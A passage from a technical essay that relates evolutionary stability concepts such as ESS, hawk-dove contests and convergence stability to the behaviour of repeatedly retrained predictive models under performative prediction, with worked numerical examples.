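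Suppose each resident leaves one surviving offspring on average and each mutant leaves 1.1. While the mutants are rare, their number grows by 10% a generation. Once they have taken over, they compete with one another, and the average falls back to one. A resident's growth rate in its own environment is always zero, because a settled population neither grows nor shrinks.

A mutant with negative invasion fitness dies out. If its invasion fitness is positive, it can spread, though it may still die out by chance while there are only a few copies of it.

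An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare mutant can invade once the population plays it. For contests between pairs of animals, payoffs can stand in for growth rates. Let W(θ, φ) be the average payoff of an animal that plays φ among residents who play θ. Maynard Smith and Price call θ an ESS if, for every other strategy φ,

$$W(\theta,\theta) > W(\theta,\varphi), \quad\text{or}\quad W(\theta,\theta) = W(\theta,\varphi)\ \text{ and }\ W(\varphi,\theta) > W(\varphi,\varphi)$$

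The second alternative deals with ties. A mutant that does exactly as well as the residents can become more common by chance, until mutants regularly meet each other. The residents must then do better against mutants than the mutants do. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, derives this from the average payoffs in a mixed population. If a share s of the animals are mutants, a resident's advantage is

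$$(1-s)\,\big[W(\theta,\theta)-W(\theta,\varphi)\big] + s\,\big[W(\varphi,\theta)-W(\varphi,\varphi)\big]$$

When s is tiny, the first bracket decides the sign unless it is zero.

The 1973 simulation contains such a tie. Mice and Retaliators never start a dangerous fight with each other, so every contest among them pays 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an ESS because no type does better, but it fails the strict test because a Mouse does just as well against another Mouse. Mice can therefore become more common by chance. Once they exceed 7% of the population, a fifth type, which occasionally attacks to see whether its opponent hits back, replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

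### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, reduce the problem to two strategies. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured. A dove displays and retreats if its opponent escalates. Let the prize be worth 2 and an injury cost 4. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1. Two doves each win half the time, which averages 1. The payoffs to the animal on the left are:

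| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Doves cannot keep hawks out, since a hawk among doves earns 2 and the doves earn 1. Hawks cannot keep doves out either, since a dove among hawks earns 0 and the hawks earn −1. Now let θ be the probability with which residents escalate and φ the probability for a mutant. Averaging over the table gives

$$W(\theta,\varphi) = (1-\theta) + \varphi\,(1-2\theta)$$

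Escalating more raises the payoff when θ is below one half and lowers it when θ is above one half. At one half every strategy has a payoff of 0.5, so the tie condition determines whether one half is stable. The condition holds because W(φ, ½) − W(φ, φ) = 2(½ − φ)², which is positive for every φ other than ½. The ESS is therefore to escalate half the time. In general, Maynard Smith and Parker find that the ESS probability of escalating is the prize divided by the injury cost, or 1 if the prize is larger.

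When everyone plays θ, the average payoff is 1 − 2θ², which is 0.5 at the ESS and 1 if all are doves. Natural selection does not lead to an all-dove population, because any animal that escalated there would get a higher payoff than the doves.

The gap can be larger, as in the war of attrition, where two animals display until one gives up and both lose more fitness the longer they display. Maynard Smith shows that the ESS is to persist for a random time, and that its average payoff is zero. If everyone gave up after a very short random time, each animal would earn almost half the prize on average.

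Allowing more strategies can also close the gap. Suppose each animal can tell which arrived first. Escalating when first and giving way when second earns 1 on average among animals that do the same, because they never fight. A pure hawk or a pure dove among them earns 0.5, so the convention is an ESS and the half-and-half mixture no longer is. The reverse convention, in which the latecomer escalates, is also an ESS. Maynard Smith and Parker stress that an ESS is stable only against a specified set of alternatives. A performatively stable model is likewise stable only within its family of models, and adding a feature to those models may change which ones are stable.

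### Whether a population can reach the strategy

An ESS resists mutants once the population plays it, but gradual change may not lead the population to it. Day and Taylor (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, trace the condition for that to work by Ilan Eshel and Uzi Motro in 1981 and by Eshel in 1983. When the population's strategy is slightly below the ESS, mutants slightly above the population must do better than it, and when the population's strategy is slightly above the ESS, mutants slightly below the population must do better. Small successful mutations then move the population towards the ESS. Biologists call such a strategy convergence stable.

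Christiansen (1991), in *On Conditions for Evolutionary Stability for a Continuously Varying Character*, treats resistance to mutants and convergence as separate conditions. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, describe both cases in which only one condition holds. A "Garden of Eden" strategy resists every nearby mutant, but a population that starts close to it evolves away. A branching point is a strategy that evolution leads to but that mutants on both sides can then invade. For example, if medium-sized seeds are the most common, birds evolve medium beaks. Once all the birds have them, medium seeds run short, birds with slightly smaller or larger beaks do better, and the population can split in two.

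The hawk-dove ESS is convergence stable because an animal gets a higher payoff by escalating more when the population escalates less than half the time, and by escalating less when the population escalates more than half the time. Day and Taylor show that whenever an animal's payoff is linear in its own strategy, the ESS conditions and convergence stability are equivalent, so branching points cannot occur.

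### From strategies to models

None of these biological papers deals with predictive models. The matching below is an inference from the definitions of the two fields.

| Evolution | Retraining |
|---|---|
| Resident strategy | Deployed model θ |
| Rare mutant | Candidate model φ |
| Environment created by the residents | Data distribution D(θ) |
| Invasion fitness | DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, φ) |
| Evolutionarily stable strategy | Performatively stable model θ_PS |
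| Best strategy if everyone plays it | Performatively optimal model θ_PO |

The difference DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, φ) is positive when the candidate has a lower loss than the deployed model on the current data. In the coin example, the candidate 0.24 scores 0.1940 − 0.1924 = 0.0016 against the deployed 0.2. Any resident scores zero against itself, so 0.24 scores zero once the bank deploys it. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann point out in lecture slides, also titled *When does evolution Optimise?*, that an ESS calculation can use any quantity with the same sign as invasion fitness, so a difference in loss works even though it is not a growth rate.

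Their recipe for finding an ESS also has the form of full retraining. The first step is to find the environment that each resident produces, and the second is to find the strategy that does best in that environment. An ESS is a strategy that this procedure maps to itself, just as θ_PS satisfies G(θ) = θ. The recipe assumes that the population settles before the next mutant arrives. If the population has two possible steady states, the same resident could produce two different environments, whereas the basic theory of performative prediction allows only one data distribution per model.

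A stable model may not be an ESS if another candidate ties with it on its own data, because stability only requires it to do at least as well as every candidate there. With a strongly convex loss, the best refit is unique, so there are no ties and every stable model is an ESS. With the linear loss that made retraining alternate between 1 and −1, all candidates tie on the data that the model 0 produces. The model 0 passes the tie condition because it has a lower loss than any other model on the data that the other model produces. If the feedback were self-fulfilling instead, with the outcome −εθ, 0 would still be performatively stable but would fail the tie condition.

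Finding a counterpart to θ_PO requires a measure of how well off a population is. Invasion fitness is unsuitable because it is zero for every settled resident. In Hawk–Dove, the average payoff 1 − 2θ² takes the place of the performative risk, and its slope splits into the same two parts as the slope of PR. At θ = ½, an individual gains nothing by changing its own strategy, but the average payoff would rise if everyone escalated a little less. As Dieckmann and Ferrière emphasise, an ESS does best only in the environment it creates, and only some systems have an optimisation principle that can be used to identify it in advance.

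### Three conditions near a stable model

The same comparison shows when retraining approaches a stable model. Take a model with one parameter whose stable value is not at the edge of the permitted range, and measure θ and φ as distances from that value. Let H be the curvature of DPR in the candidate φ. Let C be its cross-derivative, which is how much the slope in φ changes when the deployed θ changes by one unit. Close to the stable model,

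$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \varphi}\,\text{DPR}(\theta,\varphi) \approx H\varphi + C\theta$$

Suppose first that the stable model is in use, so θ = 0. The slope of the loss is then Hφ. If H is positive, the loss rises on both sides of φ = 0, so no nearby candidate can invade.

Small-step retraining uses the slope at φ = θ, which is (H + C)θ. A step of size η multiplies the distance from the stable model by 1 − η(H + C), so small enough steps converge if H + C is positive and move away if it is negative. The condition H + C > 0 is convergence stability. Day and Taylor's version has the same form, with payoff in place of loss and the signs reversed.

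Full retraining moves to the point where the slope is zero, φ = −(C/H)θ. If H is positive, each round multiplies θ by −C/H, so retraining converges if |C| is below H. In that case H + C is also positive, so small steps converge too.

For a forecast under squared loss, suppose the outcome changes by b for every unit added to the forecast. Then H is 2 and C is −2b, so C is negative for self-fulfilling forecasts and positive for self-defeating ones. The examples from earlier sections fall into place:

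| Example | H | C | Small steps | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, ε = 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | Converge | Converges |
| Travel time, 50 − 1.2f | 2 | 2.4 | Converge | Overshoots further each round |
| Video, 0.1 + 3f | 2 | −6 | Move away | Moves away |
| Hawk–Dove, payoff as negative loss | 0 | 2 | Converge | Jumps between all hawks and all doves |

Strong self-defeating feedback can thus keep full retraining from converging even when small steps converge. In the travel example, H + C is 4.4, so any step size below 2/4.4, or about 0.45, converges. A full refit is equivalent to a step of 0.5, just above that limit. The stable video forecast of −0.05 is a Garden of Eden, because no candidate beats it on its own data, yet retraining from any nearby forecast moves away from it at every step size.

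Evolution in separate generations has a similar limit on step size. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (Avramopoulos, 2016) studies a rule in which each strategy's share of the population grows according to its payoff in the last round. The rule describes asexual reproduction, and computer scientists use versions of it as a learning algorithm. A population that starts near an ESS converges to it if the step size is suitable, but a poorly chosen step size can produce chaos.

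These conditions also explain why the threshold εβ/γ < 1 is conservative. The curvature H is at least γ, and |C| is at most εβ, so a ratio below 1 guarantees that |C| is below H. But |C| can also be below H when the ratio is above 1, which is consistent with the simulated bank, where retraining converged far above the threshold. The conditions on H and C apply only near the stable model, whereas the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers every starting point.

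### Stable models that cannot replace others

Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionary singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*, also ask whether a strategy can itself invade other populations while it is rare. The approximation answers this for models. A candidate's advantage over a deployed model near the stable one is

$$\text{DPR}(\theta,\theta)-\text{DPR}(\theta,\varphi) \approx \tfrac12\,(\theta-\varphi)\,\big[(H+2C)\,\theta + H\varphi\big]$$

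Setting φ = 0 shows that the stable model beats its neighbours on the data those neighbours produce only if H + 2C > 0, which is stricter than H + C > 0 when the feedback is self-fulfilling.

In Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic's example of a stable model with the highest possible risk, H is 1 and C is −0.8. While model 1 is deployed, it has a loss of −0.3, and the stable model 0 has a loss of 0 on the same data. An operator who compared only those two models would keep model 1. Retraining still reaches model 0, because each refit has a slightly lower loss than the model before it on the data that model produced.

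Two models on opposite sides of the stable one can also each beat the other on the other's data. The advantage of φ over θ and that of θ over φ sum to C(θ − φ)², so both can be positive only if C is positive. The travel forecasts of 24 and 22 minutes, between which full retraining alternated, are an example, because each is perfect on the other's data. In an animal population, two such strategies would both persist, since each does well when the other is common.

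### Where the parallel fails

A learner computes which way to adjust the model, but in evolution mutations arise in all directions and most of the harmful ones disappear. In the simplest equation that Dieckmann and Ferrière give for gradual evolution, a trait moves in the direction that raises invasion fitness, at a speed that depends on the mutation rate, the variance of the mutations and the population size. These factors, which nobody chooses, take the place of the step size η.

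*Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence* shows that when one trait evolves through mutations of small effect, the long-term result is virtually independent of how the mutations are distributed. With several traits, the distribution may matter. Suppose a company forecasts how far travel times on two roads will differ from normal, and publishing forecasts θ₁ and θ₂ makes both differences equal to 2(θ₁ − θ₂). Forecasting zero for both is stable, and gradient descent on squared loss converges to it if both forecasts use the same small step size. But if the step size for θ₁ is four times that for θ₂, the forecasts spiral away from zero, however small the step sizes are. An engineer can correct the step sizes. Unequal mutation rates could make a pair of traits spiral away from a stable point in the same way.

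Evolution can also keep several strategies in use. The hawk-dove ESS may consist of animals that each escalate half the time, or of equal numbers of pure hawks and pure doves. *Adaptive dynamics of saturated polymorphisms* (Kisdi and Geritz, 2016) explains that the number of strategies coexisting at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of environmental variables through which they affect one another. In its example, strains of a pathogen interact only through the number of uninfected hosts and the number of predators, so at most two strains can persist. An operator usually deploys one model at a time, though the mixtures of Farina and Perdomo come closer to a varied population.

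The mixed ESS in Hawk–Dove is also weaker than a typical stable model. Payoffs are linear in an animal's own strategy, so at the ESS a pure hawk gets a payoff of 0.5, the same as an animal that plays the ESS. The population stays at one half because escalating becomes the worse choice when more than half of the animals escalate. Under a strongly convex loss, by contrast, every other candidate has a strictly higher loss on the stable model's data, even if that data stays fixed. Hawk–Dove therefore resembles the linear-loss example, where the best candidate jumps from one end of the range to the other.

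Invasion fitness also assumes that the mutant is rare. Metz and colleagues note that the resident population must be large enough to dilute the mutant's effect. A bank that tries a new model on 1% of its applicants does not meet this condition if each applicant responds to her own interest rate. The test group's defaults then reflect the new model, so the bank measures PR(φ) rather than DPR(θ, φ). A navigation company that shows a new forecast to 1% of drivers learns little about PR(φ), because traffic jams depend mostly on the forecast the other 99% see.

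Finally, a learner can anticipate the response to its model. A population of doves cannot keep out the first hawk, even though the hawk's descendants will lower everyone's payoff. A bank at θ_PO may likewise be able to lower its loss on current data by refitting, but if it knows how borrowers will react, it can choose not to deploy the new model.

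## Whether retraining minimises any fixed quantity

Each refit minimises loss on the current data, but this does not guarantee that a long run of refits minimises anything. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a refit's gain on one fixed distribution has to outweigh any increase in loss from the shift that its own deployment causes. The gain was too small to do this in the example where retraining ends at the worst available model.

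The statement that retraining minimises a fixed quantity can mean four different things, roughly from weak to strong:

1. Some quantity falls in every round.
2. Small-step retraining always moves straight downhill on one fixed function, a potential.
3. A fixed score for models decides every contest between a deployed model and a candidate.
4. The quantity is the performative risk.

The numbers in the examples below are worked calculations from the definitions, not results from the cited papers.

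### A quantity that falls in every round

If εβ/γ is below 1, the contraction theorem of Perdomo and colleagues shows that every round of full retraining reduces the distance from the deployed model to θ_PS. Retraining therefore minimises this distance, but calculating it requires already knowing θ_PS, so the distance cannot explain why retraining ends there and not somewhere else.

Almost any process that converges lowers some fixed quantity. For example, the number of rounds left until the model stays within 0.001 of its limit drops by one each round. The ordinary distance to the limit may rise before it falls. Suppose a company forecasts how far travel times on two roads will differ from normal, and publishing the forecasts θ₁ and θ₂ makes both differences equal to 2(θ₁ − θ₂). Full retraining from (1, 0) gives (2, 2) and then (0, 0), which is stable. The distance to the stable forecast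 goes from 1 to 2.8 before it drops to 0. The quantity 4|θ₁ − θ₂| + |θ₁| goes from 5 to 2 to 0, and from any other start it at least halves in each round.

*A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (2017) shows that, under mild conditions, if an iteration converges to a single point from every starting point, some way of measuring distance makes every round a contraction. Finding a quantity that falls with each round of retraining therefore adds nothing to the fact that retraining converges. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) make the same point about evolution in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*. They call functions that peak at the ESS "totally uninformative" because such a function always exists: after calculating the ESS, one can choose any function with its maximum there.

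The distance that the next refit will move the model, ‖G(θ) − θ‖, falls during retraining, and an operator can measure it without knowing θ_PS. But saying that retraining minimises this distance only means that its updates get smaller.

Even the weakest claim, that retraining lowers some fixed quantity in every round, fails when full retraining cycles. For the travel forecasts that alternate between 24 and 22 minutes, that quantity would have to be both lower at 22 than at 24 and lower at 24 than at 22.

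### Small steps with one parameter

Write the gradient that small-step retraining steps against as

$$u(\theta) = \nabla_\varphi\,\text{DPR}(\theta,\varphi)\Big|_{\varphi=\theta}$$

A function V is a potential if its gradient equals u at every θ. Small retraining steps then move θ in the direction that decreases V fastest. Unlike the distance to θ_PS, V can be calculated from u alone, without knowing θ_PS.

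With one parameter a potential always exists, provided that u is continuous, because V is the area under the graph of u. For the coin, u(θ) = 2(1 − ε)θ − 2μ, so

$$V(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\theta^2 - 2\mu\theta$$

Its lowest point is μ/(1 − ε), which is the stable model. The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², so V is a different function. Apart from the constant ¼, V is the performative risk of a coin whose forecasts influence the default rate half as strongly. If the bank starts from the optimal model, θ = 1/3, and takes steps of size 0.25, the two move in opposite directions:

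| Round | Deployed θ | Potential V | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | −0.0444 | 0.1833 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.0480 | 0.1840 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.0493 | 0.1850 |
| 3 | 0.268 | −0.0497 | 0.1859 |
| Limit | 0.25 | −0.0500 | 0.1875 |

In the example with the worst available model, where β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, the potential is 0.1θ² and the performative risk is −0.3θ². The point θ = 0 therefore minimises the potential but maximises the performative risk.

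Even when retraining has a potential, it may not converge to a stable model between the limits of the allowed range. When promotion adds three minutes of viewing for each predicted minute, the video site's potential is −2θ² − 0.2θ, which has its maximum at the stable forecast of −0.05. Small retraining steps lower the potential, so they move the forecast away from −0.05. If the site only allows forecasts from −1 to 1, the forecast ends at one of those limits.

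Steps also have to be short enough. The potential for the travel times 50 − 1.2f is 2.2(f − 22.7)², leaving out a constant. A full refit, which equals a step of size 0.5, takes the forecast from 24 to 21.2 and raises V from 3.6 to 5.1, because the step leaps across the valley and lands higher up the other side. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, show that even well-behaved steps do not follow V exactly. To a first approximation, steps of size η follow a continuous descent on

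$$V(\theta) + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert \nabla V(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The extra term penalises points where V is steep. In the coin table, each round of retraining leaves 60% of the gap to the stable model. Continuous descent over the same time would leave 67% on V and 62% on the corrected function. Both functions have their minimum at 0.25, so here the correction changes the speed of the descent but not where it ends.

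Software can make small-step retraining look like ordinary minimisation of the performative risk. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes it as gradient descent on a "stop-gradient" objective. The software computes PR(θ), the average loss of the deployed model on its own data, but treats the data as constant when it takes the slope. The result is u(θ), the part of the slope that ignores the data's response. The paper shows that fixed points are critical points of this objective, meaning points where u(θ) is zero. Gradient descent normally lowers its objective, but in the coin table PR(θ) rises in every round.

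### Several parameters and the symmetry test

With two or more parameters, a potential may not exist. The test uses the Jacobian of u, a table J whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate of change of uᵢ with respect to θⱼ. If u is the slope of some V, then Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ are both the second derivative of V with respect to θᵢ and θⱼ, so J must be symmetric.

The converse also holds on any open region where every loop can shrink to a point. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) states this result, and *An Elegant Analytical Resolution of the Sprott-Zeraoulia Conjecture* (2026) proves it using the Poincaré lemma. We can think of u as the slope of a landscape and add up the climbs and descents around a small square. The total is J₂₁ − J₁₂ times the area of the square, which is zero if J is symmetric. Large loops are made up of small ones, so their totals are also zero, and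 each point therefore has a single height, V.

For retraining, J is the sum of two matrices, the curvature H and the cross-derivative C. H is always symmetric, so any asymmetry in J comes from C, and therefore from how the data respond to the model.

Real data is unlikely to respond exactly symmetrically. Suppose drivers choose between a motorway and a country road. For each minute by which the motorway's forecast exceeds the country road's, the country road trip takes 0.6 minutes longer and the motorway trip 0.2 minutes less, because extra cars slow a small road more. A potential exists only if the two off-diagonal entries of J are equal. Under squared loss they are −1.2 and −0.4, so there is no potential.

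This asymmetry is harmless. If the company counted errors on the country road one third as heavily, both entries would be −0.4 and a potential V would exist. The original procedure also lowers this V, because it moves each forecast in the direction that lowers V, though it moves one of them three times as fast. More generally, if a potential V exists and each parameter has its own step size ηᵢ, then for small steps V falls by about the sum of ηᵢuᵢ², which cannot be negative. In the earlier example where both travel times differ from normal by 2(θ₁ − θ₂), unequal step sizes made the forecasts spiral away. The entries there are 4 and −4, and no reweighting of the errors can make them equal because their signs differ.

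An operator can run the symmetry test around her current model by deploying slightly altered versions of it. She raises θ₁ a little and measures how the second slope changes, then raises θ₂ instead and measures how the first slope changes. A full check takes one deployment per parameter, plus the current one.

A potential also makes stable models easier to find. As long as some permitted direction lowers the loss at a rate above τ, a suitable small step reduces V by an amount proportional to τ². V can fall only by a limited amount on a bounded set, so the search ends after a number of rounds proportional to 1/τ², however strong the feedback is. The hard problems that Anagnostides and colleagues construct lack a potential, because u there can be any rule that assigns directions to models without abrupt changes, and most such rules are not the slope of any function.

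### Retraining away from an optimal model

Weak feedback does not ensure that a potential exists. Take the loss ½‖φ‖² − φ·z and let the data be a single point:

$$z = A\theta + (1,0), \qquad A = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix A rotates θ a quarter-turn anticlockwise and halves its length. For example, suppose a studio spends θ₁ advertising a film and θ₂ advertising the book it is based on. The returns per unit of spending are z₁ for the film and z₂ for the book, the cost is half the squared length of θ, and the loss is minus the profit. The film's return is 1 − 0.5θ₂, because some people who read the book skip the film. The book's return is 0.5θ₁, because people who like the film buy the book.

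On any data the best candidate is φ = z, so each month the studio sets its spending equal to last month's returns. The ratio εβ/γ is 0.5, and the contraction theorem guarantees convergence. The performative risk is −θ₁ + ½‖θ‖², because the two cross-effects, −0.5θ₁θ₂ and 0.5θ₁θ₂, cancel. Its minimum is at (1, 0), which is the best model even if the data do not respond at all. Full retraining from that optimum gives:

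| Round | Deployed θ | Performative risk | Distance to (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.447 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | −0.375 | 0.224 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.5) | −0.344 | 0.112 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.375) | −0.398 | 0.056 |
| 4 | (0.8125, 0.375) | −0.412 | 0.028 |
| Limit | (0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | 0 |

At the start, the studio sees that the book returns 0.5 per unit and begins to advertise it. It treats the film's return as fixed, although spending on the book lowers that return. Profit falls from 0.5 to 0.344, recovers to 0.412 and settles at 0.4, so the performative risk does not move in one direction.

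The Jacobian of u has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 and −0.5 off it, so it is not symmetric and small-step retraining has no potential either. If u were the gradient of a potential, its line integral around any closed loop would be zero, but anticlockwise around a square with sides of length 1 it is −1. Small steps always head 27 degrees to one side of the stable model, (0.8, 0.4), and approach it along a spiral. The distance to the stable model still falls in every round, so the weakest of the four claims holds even though the claim about a potential fails.

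*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* grades such cases by splitting J into a symmetric part, which behaves like a potential, and an antisymmetric part, which obstructs a potential and indicates cyclic movement. For the studio, the symmetric part pulls the model towards the equilibrium, and the antisymmetric part, with entries of 0.5 and −0.5, rotates it around that point. In the earlier problem based on two players who each show heads or tails, the symmetric part is zero, so retraining only circles the equilibrium or drifts outwards.

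When the refit depends on the deployed model through a fixed matrix and a constant, Hardt gives an exact formula for the path. After t rounds, the error is the initial error multiplied t times by the matrix, here A. Each round rotates the error by a quarter-turn and halves its length, so after four rounds it points in its original direction at one sixteenth of its original length. Hardt also shows that, with finitely many parameters, such a process converges from every start exactly when all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. This condition does not require the matrix to be symmetric, so it does not require a potential.

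### A score that decides every contest

Biologists have asked a more demanding question, which is whether a single score can predict the winner whenever a mutant meets a resident. Metz and colleagues found the exact condition for such an optimisation principle. Write S for a function of strategies and Q for a function of environments. A principle exists if and only if some S and Q satisfy, for every strategy m and every environment E that a resident could create,

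$$\text{sign of the fitness of } m \text{ in } E \;=\; \text{sign of } \big[S(m) + Q(E)\big]$$

S measures how well a strategy copes, and Q measures how favourable the environment is. A settled resident θ has zero fitness in its own environment, so Q = −S(θ) there. A mutant's fitness then has the sign of S(m) − S(θ). The strategy with the higher score therefore wins, whichever of the two is the resident. Conversely, if some score decides every contest in this way, setting Q to minus the resident's score satisfies the condition.

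Metz and colleagues illustrate the condition with birds that compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, assigned at random each spring, birds without a site leave the population, and half of all old and young birds survive the winter. If each breeding bird raises 4 young, 250 birds compete for the sites in spring. A mutant type that raises 5 young then grows in number by a factor of 0.5 × 6 × 100/250 = 1.2 a year. The type that raises more young wins in any such environment, so the number of young can serve as the score.

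Once the mutants have taken over, 300 birds compete for the sites and each bird's chance of getting one has dropped from 40% to 33%. This follows from the condition, because Q falls whenever S rises. Evolution maximises the ability to cope and so creates the worst environment in which the species can still maintain itself. Metz and colleagues call this a "pessimisation or Verelendungs principle", from the German word for impoverishment.

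In *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, Rohr and Loeuille (2022) work out which properties evolution maximises in a standard model of population growth. Each individual multiplies at a rate r when alone, and each competitor reduces that rate by α, so the population settles at r/α.

If a trait affects only the growth rate when alone, r, evolution raises both r and the size of the population. If it also affects α, how much an individual suffers from each competitor, only the population size is certain to rise. For instance, residents with r = 1 and α = 0.01 number 100. A mutant with r = 0.6 and α = 0.005 grows at 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 among them, so it takes over and reaches a population of 120, although its r is lower.

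If the strength of competition depends on the traits of both parties, evolution need not maximise any of these properties. Suppose a taller plant has r = 0.9, and each shorter neighbour lowers its growth rate by only 0.008 because it gets more light. It invades the population of 100 at a rate of 0.1. Once all plants are tall, each neighbour again lowers a plant's growth rate by 0.01, and the population shrinks to 90. Rohr and Loeuille conclude that optimisation arguments do not hold in most cases, and Metz and colleagues argue that optimisation principles appear often in the literature because of how theorists set up their models.

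### Contests between pairs of coin models

Gyllenberg and colleagues list three patterns, any one of which rules out a score. Two strategies may each resist the other or each invade the other, and in both cases each would need the higher score. Three strategies may also form a cycle in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. They also prove that, under mild continuity conditions, a score exists if none of these patterns occurs and certain patterns involving ties are also absent.

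In a contest between two models, the one with the lower loss on the deployed model's data wins. For the coin, the winner is the model closer to the refit, μ + εθ. The table shows two contests with μ = 0.2, one with self-fulfilling forecasts and one with self-defeating ones.

| ε | Models | Data from | Loss of the lower model | Loss of the higher model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.41 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2541 | 0 |
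| 0.2 | 0 and 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.2500 | 0.1869 | 0.41 |
| −0.2 | 0 and 0.39 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2461 | 0.39 |
| −0.2 | 0 and 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.2500 | 0.3069 | 0 |

With ε = 0.2, each model performs better than the other on its own data, so a bank choosing only between these two would keep whichever it had deployed first. No score can reflect both comparisons, because it would have to rank 0 above 0.41 and 0.41 above 0. With ε = −0.2, each model performs better on the other's data, so a bank that always switched to the better model would alternate between them forever, and again no score can rank the two.

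Two animal types related in the same way as the self-defeating pair would coexist. *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points* (2010) explains that if the two types lie on either side of an ESS that evolution approaches gradually, both normally evolve towards it, and so towards each other, but in some models they move apart.

These pairs are less common than the table may make them seem. With ε = 0.2, no score can rank model 0 against models between 0.4 and 0.667. With ε = −0.2, the same is true for models between 0.286 and 0.4. Outside these ranges, one of the two models wins on both data sets. The range shrinks to nothing as ε approaches zero, so the ranking is nearly reliable when feedback is weak.

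Some bad pairs still exist whenever feedback shifts the refit near the stable model. As shown in the previous section, the advantage of φ on θ's data and the advantage of θ on φ's data add up to about C(θ − φ)², where C is the cross-derivative. If a score existed, two different models θ and φ that tied on θ's data would have equal scores, so they would also tie on φ's data. Both advantages would then be zero, which is possible only if C is zero. In the coin example, C is −2ε, so a score exists only if ε = 0, meaning the forecasts have no effect.

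The coin therefore has a potential but no score. At ε = 0.2 the potential is lower at 0.41 than at 0, yet 0.41 cannot replace 0 in a contest. V is reliable only for contests between close neighbours, because its slope shows which way a small step should go from each deployed model. This limitation does not affect small steps from 0, which stop at 0.25, but it matters to an operator comparing a few very different models, such as those offered by two vendors.

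The coin has no score, even though a single number, μ + εθ, describes its environment. Metz and colleagues also require that this number act in the same direction on every strategy. For example, more birds in spring are bad for every type of bird. The coin does not meet this requirement, because a wider gap between the two default rates favours models with a high θ and handicaps those with a low one.

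Cycles of three also occur in retraining. Three models can be placed around the studio's stable model (0.8, 0.4), each at a distance of 1 from it and 120 degrees apart. Because the data respond with a quarter-turn, the refit on each model's data is closest to the next model anticlockwise. That model beats the current one by 0.433, and after three replacements the studio is back at the first. Any two of these models are consistent with a score, since one beats the other on both data sets, so it takes all three to show that no score exists.

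Biologists have nevertheless had much success predicting traits by assuming that animals maximise something. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain this by noting that an ESS does maximise fitness in the environment that it creates. Someone who measures that environment in the field can therefore predict the strategy found there, but not what will happen if a new fishing regime changes the environment. Likewise, an analyst with data from the bank's stable model can recover θ = 0.25 by ordinary fitting. If the bank then doubles the effect of its scores on interest rates, so that ε rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the stable model moves to 0.333, which the analyst cannot predict from the old data alone.

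### Whether the quantity is the performative risk

Even a perfect score need not coincide with the performative risk. Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast of a price that averages 1 whatever she publishes. Higher forecasts attract speculators, who make the price more erratic, so that its variance equals the published forecast. Under squared loss,

$$\text{DPR}(\theta,\varphi) = (\varphi-1)^2 + \theta$$

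The candidate closer to 1 has the lower loss on every data set, so −(φ − 1)² is a score. The potential is (θ − 1)², and full retraining reaches 1 after a single round. Every weaker claim on the list is true. But retraining does not minimise the performative risk, (θ − 1)² + θ, which is 0.75 at its minimum, θ = 0.5, and 1 at the stable forecast, θ = 1. If an analyst has published 0.5, switching to 1 lowers her loss on the existing data from 0.75 to 0.5. After she publishes 1, the price becomes more erratic and her loss rises to 1.

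A refit depends only on the differences in risk between candidates on the same data. Adding any function of the deployed model to DPR(θ, φ), such as the θ in this example, leaves every refit, every contest and the potential unchanged, but it can move the minimum of the performative risk. Knowing how retraining behaves is therefore never enough to locate θ_PO.

The studio example can be reversed in the same way. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are forecasts of the two returns instead of spending, and the loss is ½‖φ − z‖². This loss differs from the earlier one only by ½‖z‖², which does not depend on the candidate φ, so retraining follows the same path to (0.8, 0.4). But the forecasts there are perfect and the loss is zero, so the stable model is now also optimal. At (1, 0), the former optimum, the loss is 0.125.

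Under squared loss, the average loss is the squared error in forecasting the average outcome plus the variance of the outcome. Retraining ignores the variance because only the squared error depends on the candidate. If the variance is the same whatever the operator deploys and her forecast can match the average exactly, a stable forecast has no avoidable loss and is therefore optimal. The travel-time examples meet both conditions. In the coin example, the variance depends on the deployed model, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome shrinks as its probability moves away from one half. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the squared error from 0 to 0.0044 and lowers the variance from 0.1875 to 0.1789.

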